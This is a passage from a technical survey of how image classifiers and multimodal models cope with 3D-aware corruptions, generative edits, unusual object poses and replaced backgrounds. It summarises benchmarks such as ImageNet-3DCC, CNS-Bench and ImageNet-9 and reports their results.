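Most photographs come without a depth map, so Kar and colleagues estimated depth for ImageNet pictures with a network called MiDaS. They checked this on 1,280 indoor images with known depth. Errors on images made with estimated depth had a correlation of 0.79 with errors on images made with true depth. The network again estimated surface directions. The resulting test set, ImageNet-3DCC, falls between the other two approaches. It uses real photographs and approximate geometry, but still lacks the surfaces hidden from the camera.

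A fair comparison also needs changes of similar strength. For effects that exist in both collections, such as motion blur, Kar and colleagues adjusted each severity until their altered images were, on average, as similar to the originals as images altered with the matching ImageNet-C corruption. They made this adjustment on a set of indoor images.

The robust classifiers tested followed broadly similar trends on ImageNet-C and ImageNet-3DCC, with some exceptions. A training method based on adversarial noise beat AugMix, which mixes distorted copies of each training picture, on ImageNet-C, but the two were about equal on ImageNet-3DCC. Combining AugMix with DeepAugment also helped more on ImageNet-C than on ImageNet-3DCC. Some of the progress on ImageNet-C therefore seems to be specific to flat corruptions.

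Kar and colleagues got a similar result from training. They took a network that predicts surface direction, already trained on flat corruptions, and added depth-based blur, camera motion and lighting to its training. Its error fell by 24% on the After Effects images and by 8% on the flat corruptions. The added training had an advantage on the After Effects images because they contain the same kind of blur.

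### How current models score

ImageNet-C is still in use. *DINOv3* (2025) introduces a large vision model trained without labels and reports that this model is the most robust to ImageNet-C corruptions of those compared.

Scores on ImageNet-3DCC are lower for small networks. *Later Is Better* (2026) studies ways to make vision transformers (networks that process a picture as a sequence of patches) more efficient. It tests two small ones, DeiT-S and ViT-S, on twelve of the ImageNet-3DCC corruptions at the highest severity. Their average accuracy is between 41.5% and 42.9%, depending on the network and the method. On ImageNet-C̄, another set of flat corruptions, they average between 47.3% and 50.9%.

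The two sets contain different kinds of corruption, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of depth alone. One of the twelve corruptions is bit error, which imitates a faulty video transmission, and accuracy on it is only 15.5% to 17.0%. Without it, DeiT-S's lowest average would rise from 42.2% to 44.6%. Both networks also processed fewer patches than usual to save computation, so larger models may well do better.

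*VLM-RobustBench* (2026) applies the mCE formula to multimodal language models, with Gemma-3-12B as the reference. On MMBench, a general test of questions about images, Qwen3-VL-30B made between 56% and 71% as many errors as Gemma-3-12B, depending on the category of damage. On the harder MMMU-Pro, where Gemma-3-12B answered only 31.2% of questions correctly on clean images, all the models had mCE scores between 85% and 102%. These percentages aren't comparable with ResNet-50's 76.7%, because the reference model and the task are both different.

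### Editing images with a generative model

Realistic snow is hard to render, and a rendered test needs a 3D model of every object. A text-to-image model avoids both problems because it can draw a pelican in snow from a written prompt. But adding "in heavy snow" to the prompt gives no control over how much snow appears, and often changes the pelican too. *CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025) adds the snow gradually.

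They used Stable Diffusion 2.0, which makes a picture by removing noise over many steps. For each class and each kind of change, they trained a LoRA adapter, a compact set of adjustments Δw to the model's weights w. The adapter captures the difference between "pelican" and "pelican in heavy snow". The model then draws with the weights

w + s · Δw

At s = 0 the image doesn't change, and larger values add more snow. The benchmark uses values from 0 to 2.5 in increments of 0.5, but any value in between also works. The adapter stays off for the first quarter of the generation steps, when the model sets the layout of the picture, so the pelican keeps roughly the same shape and position. Unlike β in the fog formula, s has no physical unit, and doubling it doesn't mean twice as much snow.

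CNS-Bench covers 100 ImageNet classes and fourteen changes. Eight are styles: cartoon, plush toy, pencil sketch, painting, sculpture, graffiti, video game and tattoo. The other six are heavy snow, rain, fog, smog, dust and sandstorm.

At high settings, the pelican can disappear, and an error then no longer shows a weakness in the classifier. Dünkel and colleagues therefore use four automatic checks. Two use CLIP, a model that links images to text, to measure how well the picture fits the class name with and without the change. The other two compare the edited picture with the unedited one, using image features from CLIP and DINOv2, an earlier version of DINOv3. The software discards a picture if it fails two of the four checks. On images that people had labelled, this filter caught 88% of the pictures that had lost their class and wrongly discarded 12% of the good ones. A simpler filter based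 only on CLIP's text matching caught 90% but discarded 36% of the good ones. Many of those good pictures were difficult to classify, so discarding them made classifiers look more robust than they were.

Dünkel and colleagues tested more than 40 classifiers and found that rankings can change with the strength of the change. The average accuracies of four of them, over all fourteen changes, include an example:

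| Classifier | s = 0 | s = 1.5 | s = 2.0 | s = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 91% | 85% | 80% | 72% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 93% | 89% | 85% | 79% |
| CLIP ViT-L (336-pixel input) | 88% | 87% | 86% | 83% |
| DINOv2 ViT-L | 92% | 91% | 89% | 86% |

ConvNeXt-B, a modern convolutional network, is five points ahead of the CLIP model at the weakest change and four points behind at the strongest. Testing at only one strength, or averaging over all of them, would hide this crossover. However, the images were filtered using CLIP and DINOv2, which tends to remove those that score as unlike the original class under these two models. This may give classifiers built on them an advantage.

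The failure point, the researchers' term for the strength at which a classifier first fails on a given picture, also depends on the type of change. With snow, failures build up gradually, but with the cartoon style, many occur suddenly at about s = 1.5. Dünkel and colleagues suggest that classifiers may start answering "comic book", one of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. If so, some of these errors arguably describe the picture correctly.

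They also conclude that visual state-space models, a newer type of network, are more robust than transformers and convolutional networks. The evidence for this is weak, because the comparison included only one state-space model and the training recipe made far more difference than the type of network. On a measure of accuracy loss relative to AlexNet's, where lower is better, the state-space model VMamba scored 0.574 and DeiT3, a transformer with a modern training recipe, scored 0.610. A transformer of the same size trained with an older recipe scored 0.926.

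Generative editing also gives weaker control over what stays the same. A renderer keeps the camera and lights fixed unless a control changes them, but an image generator may have learned to associate snow with flat light or pine trees, so adding snow may add those too. Dünkel and colleagues acknowledge that they can't always attribute a failure to the intended change.

### What one more setting costs

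One render can serve many post-processing tests. A tester who saves a clean render of the mug can apply all 95 settings of 3DB's corruption control (nineteen types at five severities) to that file, but each new pose needs a new render. Leclerc and colleagues report 15 seconds per image for a complex environment. At that rate, rendering 100 poses takes 25 minutes, while rendering each of the 9,500 combinations of pose and corruption separately would take almost 40 hours.

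| Change | Approximate time per image | Needed beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform blur | 4 to 7 milliseconds | a finished image |
| Blur by depth layers | 7 milliseconds | an image and its depth map |
| Generative edit in CNS-Bench | 3 seconds | 1 to 2 hours of training for each class and change |
| New render in 3DB | 15 seconds | a 3D model and environment |

The blur times come from Kar and colleagues and from Müller and colleagues. The hardware differs from row to row, so only large differences in time mean much. Using depth adds little to the time a blur takes once the depth map exists. Training the 1,400 adapters for CNS-Bench took about 2,000 GPU hours, several times as long as generating the images. The final benchmark includes fewer than half of the roughly 420,000 images generated.

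### Choosing between them

Post-processing is the right choice for anything that happens after light reaches the sensor, such as JPEG compression or an error in transmission. These changes affect pixels in a real camera's images too, so using the 3D scene has no benefit. Post-processing also works on real photographs from all 1,000 ImageNet classes, whereas Leclerc and colleagues had 3D models for only sixteen. It is also suitable for lens blur if everything in view is far away.

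A rendered control is necessary when the change would reveal a new surface, move a shadow or put one object in front of another. If the tester has a 3D scene, it is also the better choice for fog and close-range defocus. A tester who has only photographs can reasonably use estimated depth for these two effects instead. Generative editing is most useful for changes that are hard to model in 3D, such as snow or a drawing style, as long as the tester doesn't need to know exactly which property caused the error.

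Many tests need changes both before and after rendering. To test how well a classifier would work on images from a cheap webcam, a tester could render a mug in 100 poses with depth-dependent blur, then add sensor noise to each saved image and compress it, following the order in which a camera does this.

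## Rotating and moving the object

An object's pose is its position and rotation relative to the camera. In 2018, a standard classifier mislabelled about 97% of the random poses of a typical object, although it recognised the same objects well in ordinary views. Later networks lose much less accuracy when an object turns, and by 2024 one family of multimodal models could name rotated objects almost as well as people. Models are still poor at judging how far an object has turned.

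### Six numbers for a pose

To change an object's pose, a renderer moves every vertex of its mesh. Alcorn and colleagues use this formula:

v′ = T + R_y R_p R_r v

Here v holds a vertex's three coordinates and v′ its new ones. The matrices R_y, R_p and R_r rotate the object by its yaw, pitch and roll, and T = (x_δ, y_δ, z_δ) shifts it. If x points right, y points up and z points towards the camera, a rotation by an angle θ moves a vertex at (x, y, z) as follows:

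| Rotation | New coordinates | Effect on an upright mug |
|---|---|---|
| Yaw | (x cos θ + z sin θ, y, −x sin θ + z cos θ) | spins it on the table |
| Pitch | (x, y cos θ − z sin θ, y sin θ + z cos θ) | tips its rim towards or away from the camera |
| Roll | (x cos θ − y sin θ, x sin θ + y cos θ, z) | tilts it sideways, like a picture hanging crooked |

If a mug's handle points right, with its tip at (1, 0, 0), a yaw of 90 degrees moves the tip to (0, 0, −1), directly behind the mug. A roll of 90 degrees instead moves the tip to (0, 1, 0), so the handle points straight up and stays in view.

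The matrix next to v acts first, so the object rolls, pitches, yaws, and then moves to its new position. If the object moved first, the rotations would swing it around the centre of the scene. The first two numbers in T move the object across the picture, and the third, depth, changes its distance from the camera. Doubling the distance halves the object's width in the picture and cuts its area to a quarter.

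### Three million poses per object

Alcorn and colleagues chose thirty ImageNet classes of objects found around roads, such as school bus, traffic light and umbrella. They bought about 100 3D models and kept the thirty that looked most realistic and that Inception-v3, their main classifier, recognised with high confidence. As a check, they rendered each object upright at twelve yaw angles and three distances. Inception-v3 labelled 83.23% of these views correctly, compared with 77.45% of ImageNet's photographs. The score was higher partly because of how they selected the models, but it still shows that the renders were good enough to recognise and that accuracy stays high when an upright object turns through a full circle.

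The researchers then drew all six pose parameters at random. Each angle could take any value in a full circle, depth varied over 28 units, and the object's centre could be anywhere in the picture. They rendered a million poses of each object at each of three light levels, all against a plain grey background.

The median accuracy across the thirty objects was 3.09%. The jeep scored lowest, at 0.29%, and the umbrella highest, at 49.88%. The mean was 7.1%, raised by a few high scores like the umbrella's. Lighting made little difference in absolute terms: the median gap between an object's best and worst light levels was 2.29 percentage points. The wrong answers included 990 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes.

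### Testing the 97% claim

Alcorn and colleagues summarise this result as a failure on 97% of the pose space (all the positions and rotations that the test allowed). This percentage depends heavily on the range of distances. The random test probably placed objects 2 to 30 units from the camera, the range used with a second renderer that the researchers set up to match the first. The ordinary views used distances of 4, 6 and 8, so about 79% of the random poses put the object further away than any ordinary view did. A bus that just fills the picture at 4 units takes up only 13% of its width at 30. With a range up to 300 units, the same network's error rate would have been even closer to 100%.

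The random angles also make some rotations more likely than others. Suppose the front of a bus points along the z-axis. Roll leaves the front pointing the same way, pitch raises or lowers it, and yaw turns it around the vertical. Pitch therefore sets the latitude at which the front points, as on a globe. With uniform pitch, bands of latitude of equal width get the same share of poses, although the bands near the poles cover much less of the globe. The front points within 30 degrees of straight up or down in a third of the sampled poses. If all rotations were equally likely, that share would be 1 − cos 30°, or 13%.

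This bias can't account for much of the error rate. Weighting each sampled pose by (π/2)|cos p|, where p is the pitch, would make all rotations count equally. No weight exceeds π/2, or about 1.57, so the correction could raise the median accuracy from 3.09% to at most 4.9%.

Distance could matter more. If every correct answer came from the 21% of poses within 8 units of the camera, median accuracy at those distances would be 14.4%, or at most 23% after correcting for rotation as well. So if the distances did run from 2 to 30, Inception-v3 still failed on at least 77% of a typical object's random poses within the ordinary range. Small size can't be the whole problem either. In the same random test, the network's error rates on three footballs were only 4%, 4% and 5%. A football looks much the same from every side, so its rotation hardly matters.

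The experiment is good evidence that this network recognised most of the thirty objects only from a limited set of views. It doesn't show how often the network would fail on a real road, where buses are rarely upside down. There is also no human score to compare with 3.09%, and some of the renders may not contain enough information for anyone to name the object. Alcorn and colleagues themselves say that assigning an arbitrary pose to a class is an ill-posed task. The scoring was also strict, because confusing the minivan, the minibus and the beach wagon with one another counted as an error, and each of the three scored below 1%.

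### Changing one parameter at a time

In a further test, the researchers took 100 random poses of each object that Inception-v3 had labelled correctly. For each pose they drew 100 new values of one parameter and kept the other five fixed. The table gives medians across the objects:

| Parameter | New values that caused an error | Smallest change that caused an error |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal position | 42% | 2.0 pixels |
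| Vertical position | 49% | 4.5 pixels |
| Depth | 81% | 5.4% of the object's area in the picture |
| Yaw | 69% | 10.31° |
| Pitch | 83% | 8.02° |
| Roll | 81% | 9.17° |

The rotations started from random poses that the network happened to classify correctly, often with low confidence. For a typical object, the network's median confidence when correct was 0.41, compared with an average of 0.78 in the ordinary views. A small change is more likely to flip a low-confidence answer, so these results do not show that tilting an upright bus by 8 degrees usually changes its label. Most of the starting poses also had an unusual pitch or roll already, which explains why yaw looks so harmful here even though upright objects stayed easy to recognise through a full turn.

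### Other networks, and training on random poses

For each object, Alcorn and colleagues tested other networks on 1,350 poses that Inception-v3 had mislabelled with a confidence of at least 0.9. AlexNet mislabelled 99.9% of them and ResNet-50 99.4%. AlexNet also mislabelled 99.67% of random poses, so its errors on the selected poses are not strong evidence that it shares Inception-v3's weaknesses.

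YOLOv3, a network that finds and labels objects within a picture, could be tested with thirteen of the objects. It failed on 75.5% of the poses that Inception-v3 got wrong, but on only 19% of a sample of poses that Inception-v3 got right.

The researchers also trained an AlexNet on ImageNet's photographs plus 1,300 difficult renders of each of the thirty objects. It misclassified 6.7% of random poses of those objects, compared with 99.67% for the ordinary AlexNet. On seven new 3D models from the same classes, it still misclassified 89.2% of poses, compared with 99.81%. With only one 3D model per class to learn from, the network could succeed by memorising that model's colours and markings. Alcorn and colleagues thought that many more 3D models might help, but no large collection of sufficient quality existed at the time.

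### Which side the camera sees

The results for footballs suggest that the effect of rotation depends on the object's shape, and Leclerc and colleagues found the same with ResNet-18. Its accuracy changed little as a tennis ball or a baseball turned, but varied widely as a drill turned.

They also used UV maps to draw heat maps of accuracy. For a point u on the surface, the value is

accuracy(u) = (correct renders in which u is visible) / (all renders in which u is visible)

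The maps confirmed that unusual viewpoints lower accuracy. The bottom rim of the coffee mug had a high value, so the network may recognise mugs better from below.

A part of the object can have a high value even if the network doesn't use it. A camera low enough to see the bottom rim of an upright mug can't see into it, and ResNet-18 did worse when the inside was visible. The rim may have a high value only because it appears in views that hide the inside. Covering the rim while keeping the camera and mug still would help to show whether the network uses it.

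### Thirty-eight networks in 2022

In *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, Abbas and Deny (2022) tested 38 networks newer than Inception-v3. They used seventeen objects that a ResNet-50 recognised more than 90% of the time within 10 degrees of upright. They rotated each object about one axis at a time in steps of 2 degrees, on three backgrounds, and left out rotations that produce ordinary views, such as a truck turning on level ground. The object stayed in the centre at a fixed distance, so it was never very small or partly hidden, as some objects were in the 2018 test.

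Under these conditions, the networks lost between 14.5 and 45.5 percentage points compared with nearly upright views, and 29.5 on average. Noisy Student EfficientNet-L2, trained on 300 million images, lost the least. A smaller network trained by the same method on the same images did no better than many networks with far less training data. SWAG, trained on 3.6 billion images, didn't beat Noisy Student EfficientNet-L2, whose training, unlike SWAG's, included rotated and slanted copies of the training images. The number of images, the size of the network and the training method therefore all seem to matter.

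When the object was rotated out of the picture plane, all the networks performed worst at about 90 degrees. This is probably because a quarter turn often points the object's long axis at the camera or shows only its top or underside, while a half turn shows a familiar outline upside down.

Rotating the object within the picture plane was only slightly less harmful for most networks. Abbas and Deny tested this with an upright background and with one that turned with the object. The weaker networks were more accurate with the upright background, probably because they could still use it as a clue, while the best networks were more accurate when everything turned together. Noisy Student handled whole-image rotation especially well but still lost accuracy when only the object turned, so training on rotated images had not made it robust to rotated objects.

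Accuracy fell less on real footage than on the renders. On CO3D, a collection of videos filmed by people walking around everyday objects, average accuracy was 5.2 points lower than on ordinary photographs of the same classes, but four networks trained on very large datasets lost almost no accuracy. Someone walking around a chair rarely films it from underneath, so these videos contain fewer extreme views than the renders.

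### People and models

Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) provided the missing human score in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*. They rendered 51 objects without a background, both upright and rotated, and asked 24 people to choose between two labels for each picture. They gave the same choice to five image classifiers and seven models that connect images with text.

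With unlimited time, people chose correctly for 98.9% of the rotated objects. The five classifiers' average accuracy fell from 99.6% on upright objects to 67.1% on rotated ones. Random guessing would score 50%, so 67.1% is equivalent to recognizing about a third of the objects and choosing at random for the rest. The classifiers scored between 91.1% and 100% on objects rotated by only 10 degrees, so the artificial look of the renders was not the main cause of the drop.

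The image set was somewhat biased against networks. The researchers had included 45 of its 96 rotated images because EfficientNet mislabelled them, and for those images the wrong option was the label EfficientNet had given. But on the other 51, which EfficientNet had labelled correctly, the five classifiers still averaged only 80.0%, while people got nearly all of them right.

The models that connect images with text differed greatly:

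| Viewer | Rotated objects named correctly |
|---|---|
| People, unlimited time | 98.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 97.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 96.6% |
| GPT-4o | 84.8% |
| SigLIP | 84.0% |
| GPT-4-vision-preview | 79.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.5% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 45.8% |

All of these models are now old, so the table shows results from 2024 and is little guide to current systems. Even then, a general-purpose model could match people on this test. Ollikka and colleagues can't say why the Gemini models did so well. Gemini may have been trained on more pictures of rotated objects, or on the 3D models used in the test, which were available online. It also received the two possible labels with each picture, and could have checked each label against the picture. The image classifiers scored all 1,000 classes, and the researchers then compared the scores for those two labels.

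People needed time to do well. When a flickering pattern replaced the picture after 40 milliseconds, their accuracy on rotated objects fell to 69.8%, close to the classifiers' average. With 150 milliseconds, it was 88.4%. Ollikka and colleagues suggest that the brain may process an unusual view repeatedly, passing signals back to earlier visual areas. The classifiers process each picture once, in a fixed number of steps.

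Similar scores don't imply similar methods, so the researchers also compared which pictures each viewer got wrong. Two viewers who are each right 70% of the time will agree by chance on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of pictures. The measure they used, error consistency, counts only agreement beyond that:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The classifiers' errors were more consistent with one another than with those of people who had only 40 milliseconds to view each image. For example, the classifiers called a rotated stretcher a matchstick, perhaps because its legs resemble matchsticks. Most people named it correctly, apparently from its overall structure.

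### Restoring a familiar view

If a classifier works well on ordinary views, software could try to turn an unusual view into an ordinary one before classifying it. Singhal, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception*, built a system called FoCal that does this without retraining the classifier. A separate program, TRELLIS, generates a 3D object from the picture and renders it from viewpoints 30 degrees apart. FoCal gives each view a score, called its energy, and passes the view with the lowest energy to the classifier:

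E = γ₁ E_CLIP + γ₂ E_diff

E_CLIP is low when CLIP finds a close match between the picture and one of the class names. To compute E_diff, FoCal adds noise to the picture and measures the error when the image generator Stable Diffusion predicts that noise. This error tends to be lower for typical pictures. The weights γ₁ and γ₂ set the balance between E_CLIP and E_diff.

On a large collection of 3D models, FoCal raised accuracy on the worst viewpoints from 12.0% to 62.0%. It also raised accuracy by 43.8 points on CO3D frames where the classifier had given the correct label a probability below 0.3, and by 26.8 points where the limit was 0.5. These gains overstate the benefit for ordinary use, because the researchers picked test views on which the classifier did badly, so almost any change of view had a good chance of helping. The method is also slow, because it generates and scores many views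 for each picture.

FoCal depends on a generator to fill in the sides the camera didn't see, and generators can have trouble with unusual views too. *Twist and Compute* (2025) tested a different generator, Hunyuan3D 2.0, and found that inputs in unusual orientations produced collapsed wings and duplicate chair legs. Singhal and colleagues suggest using the correction only when a picture seems to need it, which would save time and avoid damaging views that are already clear.

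### Judging how far an object has turned

Naming a rotated object and estimating its rotation require different information. A perfect classifier would give a mug the same label at every angle, so it could discard the angle. A model that estimates how far the mug has turned must keep the angle and compare it between two pictures. A low score on rotation questions is therefore not evidence that a model fails to recognise rotated objects.

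The clearest test of this second ability dates from October 2026. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Rotated, but How Far?*, showed twelve multimodal models pairs of turntable images of 73 products, taken at known angles. Here are some of the results:

| Question | Average of 12 models | GPT-5.4 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the object turned? | 87.8% | 97.9% | 100.0% |
| Is the turn less than, equal to or more than 90°? | 37.9% | 40.3% | 93.3% |
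| Is the turn small, medium or large? | 40.5% | 53.1% | 88.9% |
| Which of nine angles is it? | 21.7% | 34.6% | 56.5% |

Random guessing would score 33.3% on the two questions with three options and 11.1% on the last. The models could usually tell that an object had turned, but most were barely better than chance at judging the size of the turn. People also found exact angles hard, but their wrong answers were usually close, such as 45 degrees instead of 30.

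In three models that Wang and colleagues examined closely, 91.8% to 100% of answers to the exact-angle questions were 0, 90 or 180 degrees. The models favoured these angles even without pictures, so the bias must come largely from text. Pictures helped the models identify pairs with no rotation, but when an object had turned, their answers carried little information about the angle.

Some of the missing information was present inside the models. The researchers trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to read the size of the turn from the internal values behind each model's answer. The probe beat the models' own answers by 17.3 to 19.2 points at sorting turns into small, medium and large, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. It was hardly better than the models at giving exact angles. Feeding information from a similar decoder back to three models as text raised their average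 scores across the eight tasks by 7.9 to 12.6 points.

*Why MLLMs Struggle to Determine Object Orientations* (2026) likewise reports that the vision parts of these models encode orientation accurately while the language parts answer poorly. The encoding was accurate even in steps of one degree, much finer than Wang and colleagues could recover. But the tasks differ, and an object's orientation in one picture may be easier to read than the difference between two pictures, especially when the probe was not trained on that object, as in the test by Wang and colleagues.

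Other 2026 tests found similar weaknesses. In *Seeing Isn't Orienting* (2026), scores were 30% lower on tasks with rotation than on tasks that asked only about an object's current pose. *Limits of Spatial Imagery Reasoning in Frontier LLM Models* (2026) turned objects by 15 degrees about three axes and asked GPT-5.2 for the direction and angle. GPT-5.2 answered correctly only for the turn to the right. *RotBench* (2025) asks models how far a whole photograph has been turned, which is a different task because turning a photograph reveals no new surfaces of the object.

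The choice of wrong answers can make a model look worse at handling a new viewpoint than it is. *4MT-VLM* (2026) tests whether models can pick, from four pictures, the one that shows the same place from another viewpoint. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 39% when the closest wrong answer was typically 6.8 metres from the correct one, but 85% when it was 31.4 metres away. The change of viewpoint was the same in both versions. The test uses whole scenes, so it is weak evidence of how well models name a single object.

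### Too few views, or no sense of shape

Classifiers may misname rotated objects because training photographs rarely show unusual views. Online pictures tend to show things upright and well lit, which Singhal and colleagues call photographer's bias. For a random selection of mislabelled poses, Alcorn and colleagues retrieved the five most similar training photographs from the object's class and found none that resembled the mislabelled pose. But they measured similarity with AlexNet's features, and a network that can't recognise an upside-down bus may also fail to match it to another upside-down bus. The gains from very large training sets are better evidence for this explanation.

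Another explanation is that networks don't represent three-dimensional shape well enough to recognise an object from a new side. The 89.2% error rate on new 3D models fits this, although a network that has seen only one model per class has had little chance to learn what members of the class have in common. *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data* (2024) makes a theoretical argument using the example of a child who handles toys in every pose but sees heavy furniture in only a few. It asks whether a network with similar experience would recognise the furniture from a new angle. For very wide networks, which are mathematically equivalent to a simpler model called a kernel machine, it finds that ordinary designs have no built-in way to apply what they learned from the toys to the furniture. The theory doesn't rule out that a large network could make up for this with enough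 varied data.

Current vision models keep some information about shape, though the amount varies by model. *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025) tested whether models could match the parts of an object across viewpoints. DINOv3, trained without labels, did best, while SigLIP2, which learns to match pictures with text, did much worse. *Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems* (2025) examined several models layer by layer. On problems with rotated text, all of them held the necessary information in earlier layers, but only CLIP and DINOv3 kept it to the end.

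Some errors occur simply because the picture doesn't show enough of the object. Abbas and Deny give the example of a hammerhead shark turned so that its head is hidden, which a person would also mistake for another kind of shark. *Not all Views are Created Equal* (2024) distinguishes such accidental views from views that are merely unfamiliar. The models it tested largely agreed on which views were accidental but differed on which were unfamiliar, as one would expect if accidental views depend on the object and unfamiliar views depend on each model's training.

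For naming objects, the better-supported explanation is a shortage of unusual views in training. Larger datasets and better training removed much of the accuracy loss without any built-in geometry, and the Gemini models came close to human accuracy. But such scores can't show whether a model has learned about shape or has just seen more views. To find out, researchers could train a network on some classes in every pose and on others only upright, then test it on the upright-only classes in new poses. A network that had learned how shape and viewpoint relate should recognise many of those objects, while one that had only stored views should fail.

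## Replacing the background

Many classifiers lose accuracy when a familiar object appears against an unfamiliar background. Recent models still do, although they lose much less than those from 2020. The loss is hard to measure because every way of replacing a background can also change something else, such as the object's edges or the light on it.

### Three ways to swap a background

Cutting and pasting needs only photographs. A mask m gives each pixel a value from 0 to 1 (object), and the new picture is

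x = m · f + (1 − m) · b

where f is the object's photograph and b is the new background. If the mask is slightly too large, a rim of the old background comes with the object. If it is too small, part of the object disappears. The pasted object also keeps its old lighting and reflections, and casts no shadow on its new surroundings.

Rendering a 3D model inside an environment map gives clean edges, with lighting and reflections that match the new scene. But the object's shading then changes with the background. The map is also only a distant picture, so a mug casts no shadow on the ground in the map unless the tester adds a surface to catch one.

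A generative model can keep the object and repaint everything around it from a written description, a technique called inpainting. It often blends the edges well, but it may add things the description didn't mention. *Consistency Beyond Contrast* (2026), which used repainted pictures to train object detectors, reports that the model tended to add extra objects suggested by the one in the foreground. The original object can also change. *Image Forgery Detection under Generative and Composited Background Replacement* (2026) covers editing tools that relight the object or adjust its colours to suit the new scene. Some tools also pass the whole picture through an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images, which can alter fine details.

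| Method | Edges | Light and reflections | Shadow on the new surroundings | The object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut and paste | often rough | stay as photographed | none | same pixels, perhaps resized |
| Environment map | clean | change with the background | only if the tester adds a surface | same 3D model, new shading |
| Generative repainting | usually smooth | depend on the tool | whatever the model draws | may change |

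### How ImageNet-9 measures the effect

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, built a cut-and-paste test that researchers still use. They grouped 370 ImageNet classes into nine broad ones: dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish. The test set, ImageNet-9, has 450 pictures per class. A program called GrabCut traced the object in each picture, and the researchers removed the test pictures where it had done badly. They then made several versions of the set:

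- Only-FG shows the object on black.
- No-FG shows the scene with the object's shape blacked out.
- Only-BG-B covers the object's whole bounding box in black, and Only-BG-T covers it with repeated strips of the background.
- Mixed-Same puts the object on a background from another picture of the same class.
- Mixed-Rand takes the background from a random class.
- Mixed-Next always takes it from the next class in the list.

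In the background-only sets, the hole left by the removed object was not filled in by a neural network, because a network that had learned that insects often appear on flowers might put an insect back.

The main measure is

background gap = accuracy on Mixed-Same − accuracy on Mixed-Rand

Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand both contain cut edges and traces of the old background, so the effects of these faults should largely cancel out when the two sets are compared. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet scored 96.2% on the original photographs, 82.3% on Mixed-Same and 76.3% on Mixed-Rand. The 6.0-point difference between the two mixed sets reflects the change of background class. Comparing Mixed-Rand with the originals would give a much larger loss of 19.9 points, but 13.9 of those points were lost even when the new background came from the right class.

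The gap was between 6.0 and 13.6 points for five networks trained on ImageNet, and between 12.6 and 22.0 points for five trained only on the nine broad classes. Xiao and colleagues found that neither finer classes nor more training pictures explained much of the difference between the two groups.

A smaller gap doesn't always mean that a network is more accurate when the background is wrong. The ResNet-50 trained on nine classes scored 75.6% on Mixed-Rand, almost the same as the ImageNet version, but had a larger gap of 14.3 points. This was mainly because it scored 89.9% on Mixed-Same, where the background helped it. It also used the background more when the object was missing, scoring 43.6% on Only-BG-T against 17.8% for the ImageNet version. Guessing would score 11.1%.

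The worst case is far worse than these averages. For 87.5% of the objects, at least one background made a network predict the background's class. This figure comes from a search over many backgrounds, so it doesn't show how often a typical background fools a network. Even the most misleading insect background fooled a network on only 52% of the other objects.

### What newer models score

Newer models do much better on both mixed sets, but the gap between the sets has changed less. Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2025) report results for DINOv2 and their own system, iFAM, in *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations*. iFAM's first stage processes the whole picture and selects the parts that seem to belong to the object. The second stage receives only those parts, so it can't use the background outside them.

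| Model | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 trained on nine classes | 89.9% | 75.6% | 14.3 |
| ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet | 82.3% | 76.3% | 6.0 |
| DINOv2 ViT-B | 93.1% | 87.1% | 6.0 |
| DINOv2 ViT-L | 95.5% | 90.2% | 5.3 |
| iFAM (ViT-B) | 93.5% | 91.1% | 2.4 |

DINOv2 ViT-L scored 13.2 points higher than the ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 on Mixed-Same and 13.9 points higher on Mixed-Rand. The comparison is rough because the results come from two papers, but most of the improvement seems to be in recognising pasted objects on any background. iFAM, which uses a smaller network, did better than DINOv2 ViT-L on random backgrounds and worse on matching ones, as expected of a system that discards context.

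Results also depend on how a tester gets nine-class answers from a model. For models with 1,000 classes, *Decomposition of Evidence, Contradiction, and Fragility in Perturbation Responses* (2026) adds up the probabilities of all the ImageNet classes within each broad class. *LeVLJEPA* (2026) instead trains a simple nine-class classifier on the features of three image encoders that learned from pictures paired with text. Their accuracy was 17.2 to 18.7 points lower on Mixed-Rand than on the original pictures. Subtracting the drop on Mixed-Same leaves gaps of 11.1 to 12.1 points, about twice DINOv2's. But the added classifier learned from ImageNet-9 pictures and may have picked up the typical backgrounds of the nine classes, as the networks of 2020 probably did.

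### Unrelated backgrounds

A random background may mislead a classifier about some objects but not others. Li (2026), in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, pasted eight kinds of object onto eight kinds of background and compared accuracy on each pairing with accuracy on the same objects on plain grey. Averaged over 20 classifiers, accuracy on airplanes was 51 points lower in front of buildings than on grey, but only 4 points lower in front of clouds. Accuracy on dogs never fell by more than about 2 points.

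Results from the same 20 classifiers then determined the hardest pairing, in which each kind of object gets a different kind of background. On new photographs, 14 other classifiers averaged 43.7% accuracy with this pairing and 50.3% with random pairings. The pairing is therefore also hard for classifiers that weren't used to find it, though airplanes on buildings and trucks on the sea caused most of the drop.

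To check for damage from pasting, Li also pasted each object back into its own photograph. If this changed a classifier's number of correct answers by more than 8 in 800, Li left that classifier out of the main comparison. Six of the 20 classifiers in the second group failed on the new photographs. Pasting objects back is a good check for cut edges, but it can't detect mismatched light, because an object always matches the light in its own photograph.

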